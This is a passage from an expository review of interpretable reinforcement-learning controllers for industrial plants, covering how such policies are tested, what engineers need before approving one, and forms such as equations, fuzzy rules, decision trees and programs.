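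Test results from a model may not hold on the real system, and controllers learned offline are especially exposed to this problem. In the cart-pole comparison, the planning method did much worse on the benchmark itself than on the learned model, and another million episodes on the model would not have shown the difference. The confidence calculated from the formula applies only to the policy running in the model, so somebody has to argue separately that the plant behaves the same way.

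*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes the same shift for software in general. Since Littlewood and Strigini's first paper, faster and cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt now is whether engineers can trust the program that runs the tests and the rule for deciding whether the system has passed.

### Searching for failures

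Random sampling wastes most tests on easy cases. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) directed their tests at the cases most likely to fail. After roughly 300,000 episodes of training, one of their policies for keeping a simulated humanoid standing let it fall about once in 110,000 episodes. By the formula above, random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more than the training took.

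Their method works in three steps:

1. During training, record each starting pose, which version of the policy was in use, and whether the body fell. Early versions fall often, so these records contain plenty of failures.
2. Train a neural network on the records to predict the probability of a fall from the starting pose and the version.
3. For the final policy, generate many starting poses, run only the one with the highest predicted probability of a fall, and repeat until the policy fails.

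For the typical humanoid policy, this search found a fall after 33 episodes, while random testing needed about 3,100 times as many. On a simulated driving task, random testing needed 198 times as many episodes as the search. The search cut the time needed for the humanoid by a smaller factor, from three days to about an hour and a quarter, most of which was spent training the predictor.

Finding one failure does not give a failure rate, because the search deliberately picks hard cases. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by weighting each failure. If a pose appears in the tests a hundred times as often as it would in use, each fall from it counts as a hundredth of a fall. With this correction, they could estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three from 15,000 episodes, while random testing needed 510,000. The 3 / p formula still applies when testers have no idea where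 the failures are, but here the predictor indicates where to look.

The method can also give misleading results. It relies on the weaker versions failing in ways related to those of the final policy, and Uesato and colleagues say it is insufficient when they don't. If the predictor overlooks one kind of failure, the estimated failure rate will often be too low. They suggest running random tests alongside the search, which at most doubles the amount of testing. They also tried the simpler method of replaying every starting pose that had caused a fall in training. For one humanoid policy, replaying found no failures, although the policy still fell from other poses.

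Later work also uses a learned guide. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model of the environment to predict which test configurations will make a policy fail, then checks these candidates with a fixed number of simulator runs. Its experiments exclude exact replays of known failures and count the distinct failure behaviours each method finds, because a search could otherwise appear to find many faults by listing slight variations of one.

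### The Go programs that lost to a weak player

Go is a board game in which players surround territory and each other's stones, and the best programs have been stronger than any human for years. In work published in 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest. KataGo stayed fixed while the attacker learned by playing against it. The attacker did not play Go well, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then surrounded the ring, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save. Human players learned the trick and used it to win without a computer's help.

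KataGo had played millions of games against itself before this, and no number of further games against ordinary opponents would have shown how badly it could lose. A failure rate depends on the mix of situations, and an opponent who looks for weaknesses changes that mix. This is less alarming for a turbine, which has no opponent, but a plant can still drift into an unusual condition on its own.

The attempts at repair matter more for controllers. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence, a different type of neural network, and repeated rounds of training against new attackers. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defence. As with the replayed humanoid poses, a policy can learn to handle the failures that testers have found and keep others like them. An engineer who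 repairs a controller this way should run a new search for failures, since retesting only the old ones will probably make the repair look better than it is.

### Testing the reasoning as well as the result

Some controllers plan by using a learned model to predict what will follow from each possible action. Engineers can test these predictions separately from the final result. In *Beyond Value* (2022), Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues tested the predictions of a program that plays Tug of War, a strategy game in which two players send troops to destroy each other's bases. The program looks two moves ahead and won 80% to 90% of its games against other learned players.

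In this method, a person writes a rule that no correct prediction can break, and a database search finds every prediction that breaks it. In Tug of War, for example, the health of a base can never increase. Lam and colleagues checked one game that the program had lost, which contained 103,520 predicted transitions from one state to the next. In 26,540 of them, about a quarter, the program predicted that the health of one enemy base would rise. It also predicted troops on the field when no building existed to produce them.

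Writing such rules seems to need little training. After half an hour of instruction, seven graduate students with no experience of the game wrote 126 rules in about an hour and a half. Of these, 98 were correct, 12 were usually true and so worth investigating, and 16 were wrong. About two-thirds of the usable rules were new rather than adapted from the examples provided.

This addresses a difficulty that return alone cannot. Someone who doesn't know the best move can still see that a base cannot heal itself. The same approach could work for the models that Hein and colleagues fit to plant records. For instance, an engineer could check whether a model ever predicts negative wear.

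The method has two limits. First, a broken rule shows that a prediction was faulty, but a faulty prediction may not lead to a bad action. This program won most of its games despite thousands of faulty predictions. Second, the method requires states that people can read, such as the health of a base or the number of troops. Lam and colleagues say it cannot yet handle programs that plan using their own internal encoding, such as MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind.

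### What would have to come from the policy's form

Suppose a plant owner wants a 50% chance of a million hours without failure but can test for only 1,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the owner essentially has to believe the plant meets that target before the test begins, because the test adds almost nothing to that belief. The belief therefore needs some other support.

A good record with similar controllers is one possible source of evidence, but it provides less assurance than people expect. If a development method has succeeded in all n attempts, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next controller falls short. Even this estimate assumes that the new controller is similar to the old ones in the ways that matter, and Littlewood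 and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

Knowledge of the policy itself is another candidate, because a readable policy can let a reader check a property for every state at once. For example, a mirror-image state should get a mirror-image push. Testing a neural network for this means trying many pairs of states, and the result covers only those pairs. The four-term cart-pole equation has no constant term, so a reader can see that reversing the sign of every input always reverses the push.

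The equation also applies the same four weights in every state, so it can't contain a special case, and a small change in the state always makes a small change in the push. A large network might respond normally in almost every state and strangely in one small region, which a million random episodes could miss. A decision tree's output can change abruptly at its thresholds, but these are all written in the tree, and an engineer can check whether the tests have reached every leaf. This is easy with four leaves, but in a tree with 1,024, some may cover situations so rare that no test reaches them.

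A readable form could also reduce the testing needed after a repair. If an engineer changes the action in one leaf of a decision tree, every earlier episode that never reached that leaf would have gone the same way, so it still counts as evidence. Retraining a network can change its behaviour anywhere, so the engineer doesn't have this reason to keep the old results.

None of this gives a failure rate for the plant, because the equation determines only the push, and whether the pole stays up also depends on the cart, the motor and the sensors. If the pole leans far enough, 10 newtons may not keep it up, whatever the policy does. A claim about failures in untested states has to be based on both facts about the policy and a description of the system, as proofs that cover all states are, and it is only as reliable as that description.

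## Finding out what engineers and operators need before approving a controller

The people who decide whether a controller runs on a plant usually know the plant well but know much less about machine learning. In 2017, Hein and colleagues claimed that such experts are more likely to deploy a learned controller if they can understand it and easily assess it. They drew on their own experience with industrial problems, with wind and gas turbines as the main examples, and wrote that they expected readable solutions to win more acceptance. They repeated the claim in 2020 without citing a source. The claim is plausible, but they offer no survey or experiment to support it.

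That experience is some evidence, since Siemens has put a learned controller on gas turbines. But the group doesn't describe a case in which an expert rejected an opaque controller and accepted a readable one, and the turbine customers accepted a neural network. The researchers also don't seem to have asked experts what they find readable. Their complexity score lets experts decide how many points each operation adds, but in the experiments they used the point values from Eureqa, a commercial program.

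Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), researchers at Google, make a similar claim in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*. They list nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real systems, one of which is that operators want explainable policies. They argue that the people who own and run a system need reassurance about what the controller is trying to do, especially when it has found an unexpected way of doing it. They also base this on practice rather than a survey. A more basic hurdle is that owners usually set a minimum level of performance, and the first policy's performance often decides whether researchers get access to the system at all. In 2024, Kohler and colleagues still listed the reasons for learning interpretable policies, and what each field requires of them, among the open questions for a research workshop.

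### Why an expert might insist on a readable controller

A readable policy helps partly because experts can compare it with the rule they already have in mind and ask about each difference. According to Hein and colleagues, high-level decisions on industrial systems usually follow best practice or the experience of the people who maintain the plant. If more fuel makes a furnace hotter, a policy that adds fuel as the temperature rises above its target probably has a sign error, and an expert can see this without running the policy.

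Engineers also have to answer questions about conditions that the plant has rarely or never been in. Desborough and Miller, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, describe the work of control engineers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills. Before a controller goes into service, these engineers train its operators and take part in hazard reviews, where a team asks what would happen if, for example, a valve jammed. An engineer who knows that the controller adds up past errors can foresee that the sum will keep growing while the valve is jammed, and that the controller may overshoot once the valve comes free. With a neural network, the engineer would have to simulate the case and trust the simulator.

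Readability helps less with finding the cause of a fault, because the cause is often outside the controller. Desborough and Miller describe a plant where an environmental team tightened the packing around leaky valves. Weeks later the valves were sticking, the operator complained of oscillations, and the control engineer had a technician loosen the packing. Reading the controller could at most have helped the engineer rule it out as the cause.

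A readable controller is also easier to adjust, which creates risks. In a scenario that Desborough and Miller call typical, a night-shift operator changes one of a controller's settings to maximize production. Nobody tells the day shift, which is trying to save energy. The day operator gets a stream of alarms, switches the controller to manual and loses some of the savings.

Whoever approves a controller may have to justify that decision after an accident. Good scores in simulation are a weaker defence than an account of what the controller did and why. An engineer therefore has good reason to want a readable controller, even if reading it does nothing to prevent the accident.

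### Why nearly all basic controllers use the same formula

Hein and colleagues cite a survey of more than 11,000 industrial controllers, in which 97% of the regulatory ones had a PID (proportional, integral and derivative) structure. A PID controller measures the error, the gap between a quantity such as temperature and its target. Its output is the sum of three terms, one proportional to the present error, one to the error accumulated over time, and one to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the multiplier for each term.

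Hein and colleagues write that engineers generally design PID controllers to be interpretable, and that industry still relies on them for this reason. Desborough and Miller, who reported the survey for the control-system supplier Honeywell, give three reasons for PID's dominance: it works very well in most applications, it is easy to understand, and every control system comes with it already programmed. Any other algorithm needs custom programming, which could take up to a hundred times the effort.

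Readability is one of the stated reasons, but the survey doesn't distinguish it from convenience. Even the case for "easy to understand" rests on the large literature on tuning and the software that helps with it, so the phrase may partly mean "easy to set up". The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) explains PID's success without mentioning readability, saying that it works reasonably well, generally needs no model of the process, and is fairly easy to tune. Models are expensive. Desborough and Miller put the engineering cost at $250 to $1,000 for each input-output pair, not counting the disruption to the plant.

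The cost of custom programming would also prevent the adoption of a new controller, even one that was perfectly readable. Many short equations that a learning algorithm might find would need custom code. The four-term cart-pole equation is an exception because it happens to amount to two PID controllers without the accumulated-error terms, one for the pole's angle and one for the cart's position.

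Another problem is that the 97% refers to regulatory controllers, which hold a single flow, level, pressure or temperature at its target. Hein and colleagues leave that layer of the plant to controllers designed by experts and want learned policies to make the higher-level decisions.

### What plants use above the basic layer

At the higher level, many plants use model predictive control. Like the planning method in the cart-pole comparison, such a controller uses a model to search for the best sequence of moves, carries out only the first, and then plans again. Engineers can inspect the model and the limits they have set, but they have no short formula that gives the action.

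This has not stopped companies from using it. Desborough and Miller put the number of installations at two to three thousand around 2000, in a market growing by about 18% a year. The industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control, or IFAC (2018), asked people in the field to rate control methods. Of the respondents, 91% said PID had a high impact at the time, and 62% said the same of model predictive control. For the future, which IFAC (2019) explains meant five years ahead, the figures were 78% for PID and 85% for model predictive control.

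Economic benefit is a likely reason to approve a controller. The IEEE Control Systems Society notes that significant economic gains usually require advanced control to set the targets for the PID controllers, and calls model predictive control the most successful technology of this kind. *Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) lists considerations that researchers tend to overlook when they hope to see a method commercialised. The list includes costs, margins, return on investment and deployment processes, but not whether staff can understand the control law.

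Once a controller is in service, operators can still refuse to use it. According to Desborough and Miller, as many as 30% of model predictive controllers were out of action, and operators had set such tight limits on a similar number that these could do almost nothing. A readable formula is not enough to keep a controller in use. Operators had also taken almost 30% of the PID controllers out of automatic control, even though these use the most familiar formula in the plant. Some of those were off for good reasons, such as being needed only at start-up. For model predictive control, Desborough and Miller recommend better displays, training and diagnostic tools for operators, none of which changes the form of the controller.

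In April 1998, Honeywell staff also visited eight customer sites and interviewed more than twenty managers, control engineers and instrument technicians about what they needed to maintain their controllers. They most often asked for technology that was simple to use, gave them information quickly, and was easy to set up and maintain. To diagnose problems, they wanted detailed records of measurements over time and insight into the process. This is weak evidence about readable policies, because Honeywell was designing a monitoring product. The list of interviewees also leaves out operators, whom Desborough and Miller describe as the controllers' real users.

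Their description of the engineers' workload may be more useful. A typical control engineer was responsible for 200 to 400 regulatory controllers, and often looked at one only after an operator reported a problem. The second half of the Siemens claim, that a controller should be easy to assess, may matter more than the first to someone this busy. Such an engineer would not read an equation that takes a day to understand, even if it is readable in principle.

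### Google's choice of a readable rule

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from Google, whose Borg system assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. When a machine runs out of memory, its remaining processors sit idle because no further job fits. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduces a system that uses language models to write programs, tests them automatically and improves the best ones. It found a new rule for choosing between machines. For each machine, let c be the share of the free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of the free memory. The rule is

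score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. Take a job that needs 4 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 8 cores and 16 gigabytes free, both shares are 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 8 cores and 64 gigabytes free, m is only 0.125 and the score is about −4.9. The rule avoids the second machine because the job would leave it with a lot of memory and few cores to use it. A reader can also see that the formula divides by zero if a job requests no memory, and can check whether this ever happens.

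The AlphaEvolve team chose this approach over deep reinforcement learning, which would have produced a neural network. The team says the readable code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, qualities it considers essential in a system so important to Google. Google has the expertise to run almost any neural network, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the choice. But because the code also performed better, we can't infer from this choice how much performance Google would have given up for readability.

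Besides reading the rule, Google tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used. Measurements after deployment confirmed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. A bad score could do only limited harm, because Borg considers only machines that can run the job. Readability may matter more, or less, where a mistake could wreck a turbine. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) compares AlphaEvolve with four other systems that score candidate programs or settings without trying each one in production, and only AlphaEvolve is reported to be used in production.

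### What the law requires

Hein and colleagues overstate the legal pressure on industrial controllers when they add that frameworks such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation enforce interpretability. The regulation covers personal data, and a turbine's temperature and pressure readings normally aren't personal data. When a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, the regulation entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic involved. Lawyers have long disputed whether this includes an explanation of the individual decision. Even if it does, a company might be able to explain an opaque model's decision afterwards.

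The EU's AI Act is more relevant to machines. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components of critical infrastructure and products among the high-risk uses. Providers of high-risk systems will have to make human oversight possible and give users enough information to interpret the output, but the Act does not require the model itself to be readable. A controller that only saves fuel, while separate equipment keeps the plant safe, may not count as high-risk.

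These duties do not apply yet because an amendment postponed the high-risk rules, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Most of the technical standards for complying with them are unfinished. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the amendment left the oversight duties unchanged, and the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that it mostly provided more time. The transparency rules that took effect on 2 August 2026 hardly affect a valve controller, because they concern matters such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system.

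### Being willing to approve and being able to judge

An engineer who wants a readable controller may still fail to notice what is wrong with it. Desborough and Miller report that, of 26,000 PID controllers assessed, 32% performed acceptably or better, 32% were only fair or poor, and 36% spent much of the time in manual mode or stuck at a limit. Performance had not improved in seven years. Worn valves and overworked engineers probably explain more of this than any difficulty with the formula, but the problems persisted even though everyone could read the formula.

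To find out whether readability improves judgement, someone would have to give engineers controllers with known faults and see which they approve. The numbers below are invented, but they show why counting approvals isn't enough. Each row describes a group of engineers who assess five sound controllers and five faulty ones.

| Form of controller | Sound ones approved | Faulty ones approved | Total approved |
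|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Readable, possible result A | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Readable, possible result B | 4 | 1 | 5 |

In result A, the readable form makes engineers more willing to approve a controller but no better at telling good controllers from faulty ones. In result B, they approve fewer controllers but catch four of the five faulty ones. The Siemens claim would be true only in A, although a plant owner should hope for B. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also aim to make experts more willing to approve a policy when they recommend explaining it until the experts are confident enough to deploy it.

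A company could start collecting better evidence without a formal experiment. Whenever an engineer rejects a proposed controller or asks for a change, the company could record the objection and, later, whether tests or operation confirmed it. The company would also need to record any faults found in controllers that engineers had approved.

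## Choosing a restricted form for the policy

No algorithm can search directly for a policy that engineers will understand, because nobody knows how to express understandability as a number. Instead, researchers usually choose a form they consider readable, such as short equations, and search all the policies of that form, called a policy class, for the one with the highest return. Hein and colleagues explicitly describe this as their method in the 2020 cart-pole comparison.

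Doshi-Velez and Kim had described the same practice three years earlier, writing that it relies largely on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They don't dismiss it, because the usual classes do look reasonable to people, and people are the right judges. But they point out that it leaves basic questions open, such as whether all members of a class are equally interpretable. They consider optimising within a class most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the class is interpretable.

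Researchers have continued the practice without that step. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* describes direct methods as searching a space of policies that the system designer has "chosen and accepted as interpretable". *SPOT* (2025), which presents a method for learning decision trees, calls them a suitable interpretable class because they consist of simple rules. Accepting a class as interpretable gives researchers a well-defined problem, since a computer can compare two short equations by their returns. Whether anyone can follow the equation with the higher return depends on what the class allows.

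### Equations

A linear equation multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The cart-pole policy from the first section is an example:

push = 6.98 × (pole angle) + 2 × (angular speed) + (cart position) + 0.94 × (cart speed)

Suppose that the pole leans 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) to the right but is turning back at 0.3 radians per second. The cart is 0.5 to the left of the middle and moving right at 0.2. Then

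push = 0.698 − 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.188 = −0.214

The result is negative, so the policy pushes left even though the pole leans right. Summarizing the equation as "push towards the lean" would mispredict the policy's action in this state, but calculating the action takes less than a minute.

A linear equation has the same weights in every state, so it cannot react gently near the target and sharply far from it. It also becomes hard to read as the number of inputs grows. In *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020) doubt that linear policies with many inputs are interpretable, especially if few of the weights are zero.

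Algebraic equations can also contain division, absolute values, conditions and tanh, a function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Hein and colleagues found this one for their hardware cart:

push = 25 × (angle now) − (angle 9 steps ago) / (0.65 + angular speed 8 steps ago) + (cart position 7 steps ago) + (cart speed 1 step ago)

The first term pushes strongly towards the lean. The division is more worrying, because the denominator is zero if the angular speed eight steps ago was −0.65, and the term becomes enormous near that value. An engineer can see this in the equation and ask whether the pole ever turns at that speed. It is much harder to say why the policy should use the cart's position from seven steps ago and not the current one.

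### Fuzzy rules and prototypes

A fuzzy rule has the form "if the state is near this point, do that". Its condition holds to some degree between 0 and 1, called the membership. Hein and colleagues calculate the membership with a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve. If a rule has a centre c and a width σ for each input s, its membership is

m = exp(−(c₁ − s₁)² / 2σ₁²) × exp(−(c₂ − s₂)² / 2σ₂²) × …

with one factor for every input. The membership is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 further away. Each rule also has an output o, and the policy averages these outputs, giving more weight to the rules with higher membership:

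action = tanh(α × (m₁o₁ + m₂o₂ + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …))

The number α sets how steeply the action changes, and an action of 1 means full force to the right.

For example, a policy might have two rules that use only the pole's angle. One is centred at 0.3 and outputs o = 1 (push right), the other is centred at −0.3 and outputs o = −1 (push left), and both have a width of 0.2. At an angle of 0.1, the memberships are 0.61 and 0.14, so the weighted average is 0.64. With α = 1, the policy pushes right with 56% of full force.

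Two such rules are enough to balance the pole. Each rule includes every input by default, so two rules with four inputs need 19 numbers: a centre and a width for each input in each rule, an output for each rule, and α. With the 180 inputs of the industrial benchmark, they would need 723, so the Siemens group also developed a version that selects inputs automatically.

Because the policy divides by the total membership, it still produces a strong action in a state far from every centre, where all the memberships are tiny but their ratios are not. Hein and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a few rules then cover every possible state. It also means that an operator can't tell from the action that no rule really applies.

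Akrour and colleagues handle this differently in a similar kind of policy. They compare the current state with a short list of prototype states, each with its own action, and add 1 to the total of the memberships in the denominator. The extra 1 works like a default rule with an action of zero. In a state far from every prototype, the action shrinks towards zero, and the low memberships show that the state is unfamiliar. An action of zero is not always safe, though, because some systems, such as a cart-pole, need active control to stay balanced.

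They also accept only prototypes that occurred during training. When they let the algorithm adjust the prototypes freely, the policies became significantly harder to interpret. Ten prototypes taken from training were enough to make a simulated robot with 28 state variables walk. An earlier method of this type used more than 3,000 prototypes for a double pendulum with four state variables.

### Decision trees

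Each question in an ordinary decision tree compares one variable with a threshold. With enough leaves, such a tree can imitate almost any policy, which is one reason Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama chose trees in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). But the tree can become large. Suppose we replace the four-term equation with a controller that can only push left or right with a fixed force. The boundary between left and right is then a slanted line through the states, and an ordinary tree has to approximate it with a staircase, adding a leaf for every step.

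A tree whose questions can combine several variables needs only one question, which is whether the push from the four-term equation is greater than zero. This tree has two leaves, half as many as the tree that Vos and Verwer trained, but its one question takes more arithmetic than all the questions in their tree together. Comparing trees by their number of leaves is fair only if they use the same kind of question.

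Lipton points out that a tree can be large even though each decision is quick. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves has 1,023 questions, but any single decision uses only ten of them. An operator can read those ten to learn why the valve has just closed, but an engineer who has to rule out a dangerous action anywhere in the tree needs to read all of it, or have a computer do so.

Bastani and colleagues chose decision trees because they make it easier for a computer to prove properties of the policy. They describe their trees, which have fewer than 1,000 nodes, as relatively small. A tree of several hundred nodes may well be small enough for such proofs but too large for a person to understand.

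### Programs

A program can combine conditions with actions that are themselves small procedures. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, learn programs for job-shop scheduling. Each job is a fixed sequence of operations on particular machines, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. Factories often use simple dispatching rules for this, such as "start the job with the shortest next operation". The learned program decides which rule to apply at each moment.

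It looks at five quantities, each between 0 and 1:

- L: how unevenly the work is spread over the machines;
- M: the share of machines that are free;
- O: the share of operations that are ready to start;
- J: how much the jobs differ in their remaining time;
- T: how much the remaining operations differ in length.

One of the learned programs reads as follows:

1. If 1.00 + 0.79L − 0.84M + 1.20O − 0.84J − 1.84T is above zero, choose the job with the most work remaining.
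2. Otherwise, if −1.11 − 0.24L + 1.66M + 1.35O − 1.98J + 1.46T is above zero, choose the job with the fewest operations remaining.
3. Otherwise, choose the job with the shortest next operation.

Hu and colleagues use the signs in the first condition to explain it. The program gives priority to the job with the most work when many operations are ready and the remaining ones are similar in length. When the lengths vary a lot, giving that job priority could tie up machines with long operations.

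That is a sensible account of one line, but the whole program is harder to predict. Suppose that L is 0.4, M is 0.5, O is 0.1 and J is 0.5, and only T changes:

| T | First sum | Second sum | Job chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.23 | not needed | most work remaining |
| 0.8 | −0.88 | −0.06 | shortest next operation |
| 0.9 | −1.06 | 0.08 | fewest operations remaining |

As the lengths become more varied, the program switches from one dispatching rule to another and then to a third. Most readers would need to do the arithmetic to see this, but they can do it, and factory staff already know the three rules.

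Hu and colleagues limit their programs to a depth of four because large programs are hard for people to understand. Four full levels would still allow 15 questions with six numbers each. They have not yet tested the programs on people and call such studies a valuable next step.

### Scoring complexity

A class such as "algebraic equations" contains equations of any length, so a search for readable ones also needs a measure of size. In their work on genetic programming, a method that breeds equations by recombining good ones, Hein and colleagues add up points for the parts of each equation:

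| Part of the equation | Points |
|---|---|
| Variable or constant | 1 |
| Plus, minus or times | 1 |
| Division | 2 |
| Logical "and" or "or" | 4 |
| Tanh or absolute value | 4 |
| "If" | 5 |

The four-term cart-pole equation gets one point for each of its four variables, three constants, three multiplications and three plus signs, which gives the total of 13 mentioned in the first section. The neural network for cart-pole scores 2,471, and the networks for mountain car and the industrial benchmark score 1,581 and 43,617.

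Such large differences are informative even if the exact points are debatable, but small ones are not. The hardware equation has five variables (5 points), two constants (2), one multiplication (1), one division (2), and four plus and minus signs (4). Its total of 14 is only one point more than the simple equation's, even though it has a denominator that can reach zero and uses readings from five different moments. A reading from nine steps ago adds as many points as a current one.

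Experts can set these points themselves, which makes sense because the points determine which equations count as simple. A control engineer who works with saturating valves might give tanh one point, while a plant operator who has never seen the function might give it twenty. The search could then return a different equation for each of them.

However, points for individual parts cannot capture everything that matters to an expert. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one. If so, an engineer might prefer an equation with an extra term for a familiar effect to a shorter one that leaves it out. No setting of the points would produce that preference, because it depends on what the term means.

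### The trade-off between performance and complexity

A longer equation can usually perform better, so there is often no single policy that is best in both performance and simplicity. The alternative is to keep every policy for which all simpler policies perform worse and all better-performing policies are more complex. This set is called the Pareto front.

The trees that Ringer and Tokic pruned for a simulated moon lander show how this works. Here are four of them, with their average returns:

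| Leaves | Average return |
|---|---|
| 29 | 185 |
| 32 | 206 |
| 126 | 164 |
| 1,024 | 237 |

The 126-leaf tree is not on the front, because the 32-leaf tree is both smaller and better. The other three are defensible choices. The difference in average return between the 29-leaf and 32-leaf trees could easily be chance, though, since returns varied by about 90 or more around each average.

When policies are equations, Hein and colleagues keep the best one found at each complexity score. In mountain car, the slow single-term policy scores 1, and from a score of 5 onwards the typical penalty is within about 2% of the neural network's on the learned model. Comparing these policies lets an engineer see what the extra terms add and decide whether the extra speed justifies four more points of complexity.

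The front also lets experts compare solutions from separate searches. Ten searches on cart-pole found equations with nearly the same ratios between the important weights. On the industrial benchmark, the equations for shift always combined the setpoint with the value of shift from two to four steps earlier. A pattern that turns up in every search probably reflects the task or the learned model, and an expert can judge whether it makes physical sense.

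But the front does not show how complex a policy can become before people can no longer read it. Researchers have to choose a cut-off, and they have done so in different ways. Hein and colleagues set a maximum score of 100. Hu and colleagues took their depth limit from earlier work on programs. According to *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, another group allowed only six symbols per formula. They did this to keep the computation manageable rather than to keep the formulas readable, because the number of possible formulas grows very quickly with length.

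### Short rules with unreadable inputs

A rule can be short and still mean nothing to the person reading it. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) presents linear equations as interpretable boundaries between the actions of game-playing policies. One equation for the arcade game *Ms. Pac-Man* starts with 7.37 + 0.000277x₂ − 0.000194x₄ − 0.0083x₅, followed by five more terms. It would score 33 points on the Siemens scale, well below the limit of 100. Without knowing what the inputs represent, a reader can calculate the result but cannot judge whether it is sensible.

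Lipton treats this as a separate requirement called decomposability: every input, parameter and calculation must have an intuitive explanation. A model with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs fails this requirement, however simple the rest of the model is. Lipton also warns that the weights can change with the choice of inputs. A model of flu risk might give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether it also includes signs of old age or weak immunity.

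The weights in a policy can be misread even when its inputs are well documented. In the policies that Hein and colleagues print for the industrial benchmark, each input is a variable minus its average, divided by its standard deviation. A shift of 60 enters the equation as (60 − 49.45) / 29.22, or 0.36. If velocity and shift have the same weight, one unit of velocity has more than twice the effect of one unit of shift, because velocity varied much less in the data. Engineers can convert the weights using the averages and standard deviations listed in the paper, but they have to know that the conversion is needed.

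Names can also mislead readers. Hu and colleagues call the quantity L "machine load balance", but it is 0 when all machines have equal work and rises as the load becomes uneven. A reader who trusts the name would interpret L's weight backwards.

When the input is an image, someone first has to convert it into named quantities. The decision tree that Bastani and colleagues trained to play *Pong*, a simple video game of table tennis, receives a symbolic description of the game instead of pixels. They consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems. But if a neural network extracted those quantities from camera images, part of the controller would be opaque again, and an engineer who understood the tree perfectly could still miss an error in the network's estimate of the ball's position.

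### Policies in the class that nobody can read

Lipton's warning about deep decision trees also applies to long equations and rule lists. It would therefore be more accurate to call a specific class understandable, such as "trees with at most 16 leaves and one named variable per question", than to call trees in general understandable. The narrower claim is also much easier to test on people.

Size limits are only a rough guide to how understandable a policy is. Ringer and Tokic count a tree's leaves because the number doesn't depend on how the tree is written out, but they note that readers may find a larger tree clearer than a smaller one if its questions use attributes they understand. Comparing different forms is harder. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few inputs with one that uses few prototypes. The four-term equation and the ten-prototype walking policy present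 this problem, and neither the Siemens score nor a count of leaves solves it.

### Classes without a good policy

A class can also be too narrow to contain a policy that works. Suppose a fan should run at full speed when a room is 5°C too hot or 5°C too cold, and stand still when the temperature is right. No linear equation in the temperature error can do this. Its value at zero error is the average of its values at +5 and −5, so the fan would also run at full speed when the temperature is right. Allowing absolute values solves the problem, because the fan's speed can then be a constant times the absolute value of the error, a policy that scores only about seven points.

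In harder tasks, the loss in performance may be less obvious. Akrour and colleagues note that a simple policy may need a completely different strategy from a complex one, such as crawling instead of running. Such a policy could still get a respectable return, and engineers might approve it without realising that a less restricted policy would have performed better. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* finds that performance and readability conflict more as problems grow, and that most work on fully interpretable policies deals with toy problems.

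Theory offers some reassurance, but not much for small policies. Hu and colleagues prove that the best program of depth d loses at most

(L_V + L_Q) / (1 − γ) × c^d

compared with the best possible policy. Here γ is the discount factor, and L_V and L_Q describe how quickly the value of a situation can change with the five quantities. The proof assumes that each question narrows the region of states it applies to by at least a fixed factor c. With five quantities this narrowing is slow. If each question halves the range of one quantity, four levels of questions reduce the diameter of the region by only about 37%. "Best possible" also means best among policies that pick from the same five dispatching rules, so the proof is silent about schedules that those rules cannot produce.

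That second restriction, to five dispatching rules, may matter more than the form of the program. On benchmark problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, the program's schedules took 9.1% longer than the best known ones, while a conventional solver with an hour per problem came within 0.02%. A neural network that picked from the same five rules did worse than the program, with schedules 17% longer than the best known, so the program form was probably not what held the method back. With 100 jobs and 20 machines, the program beat the solver, with schedules only 1% longer than the best known ones, compared with 3.9% for the solver.

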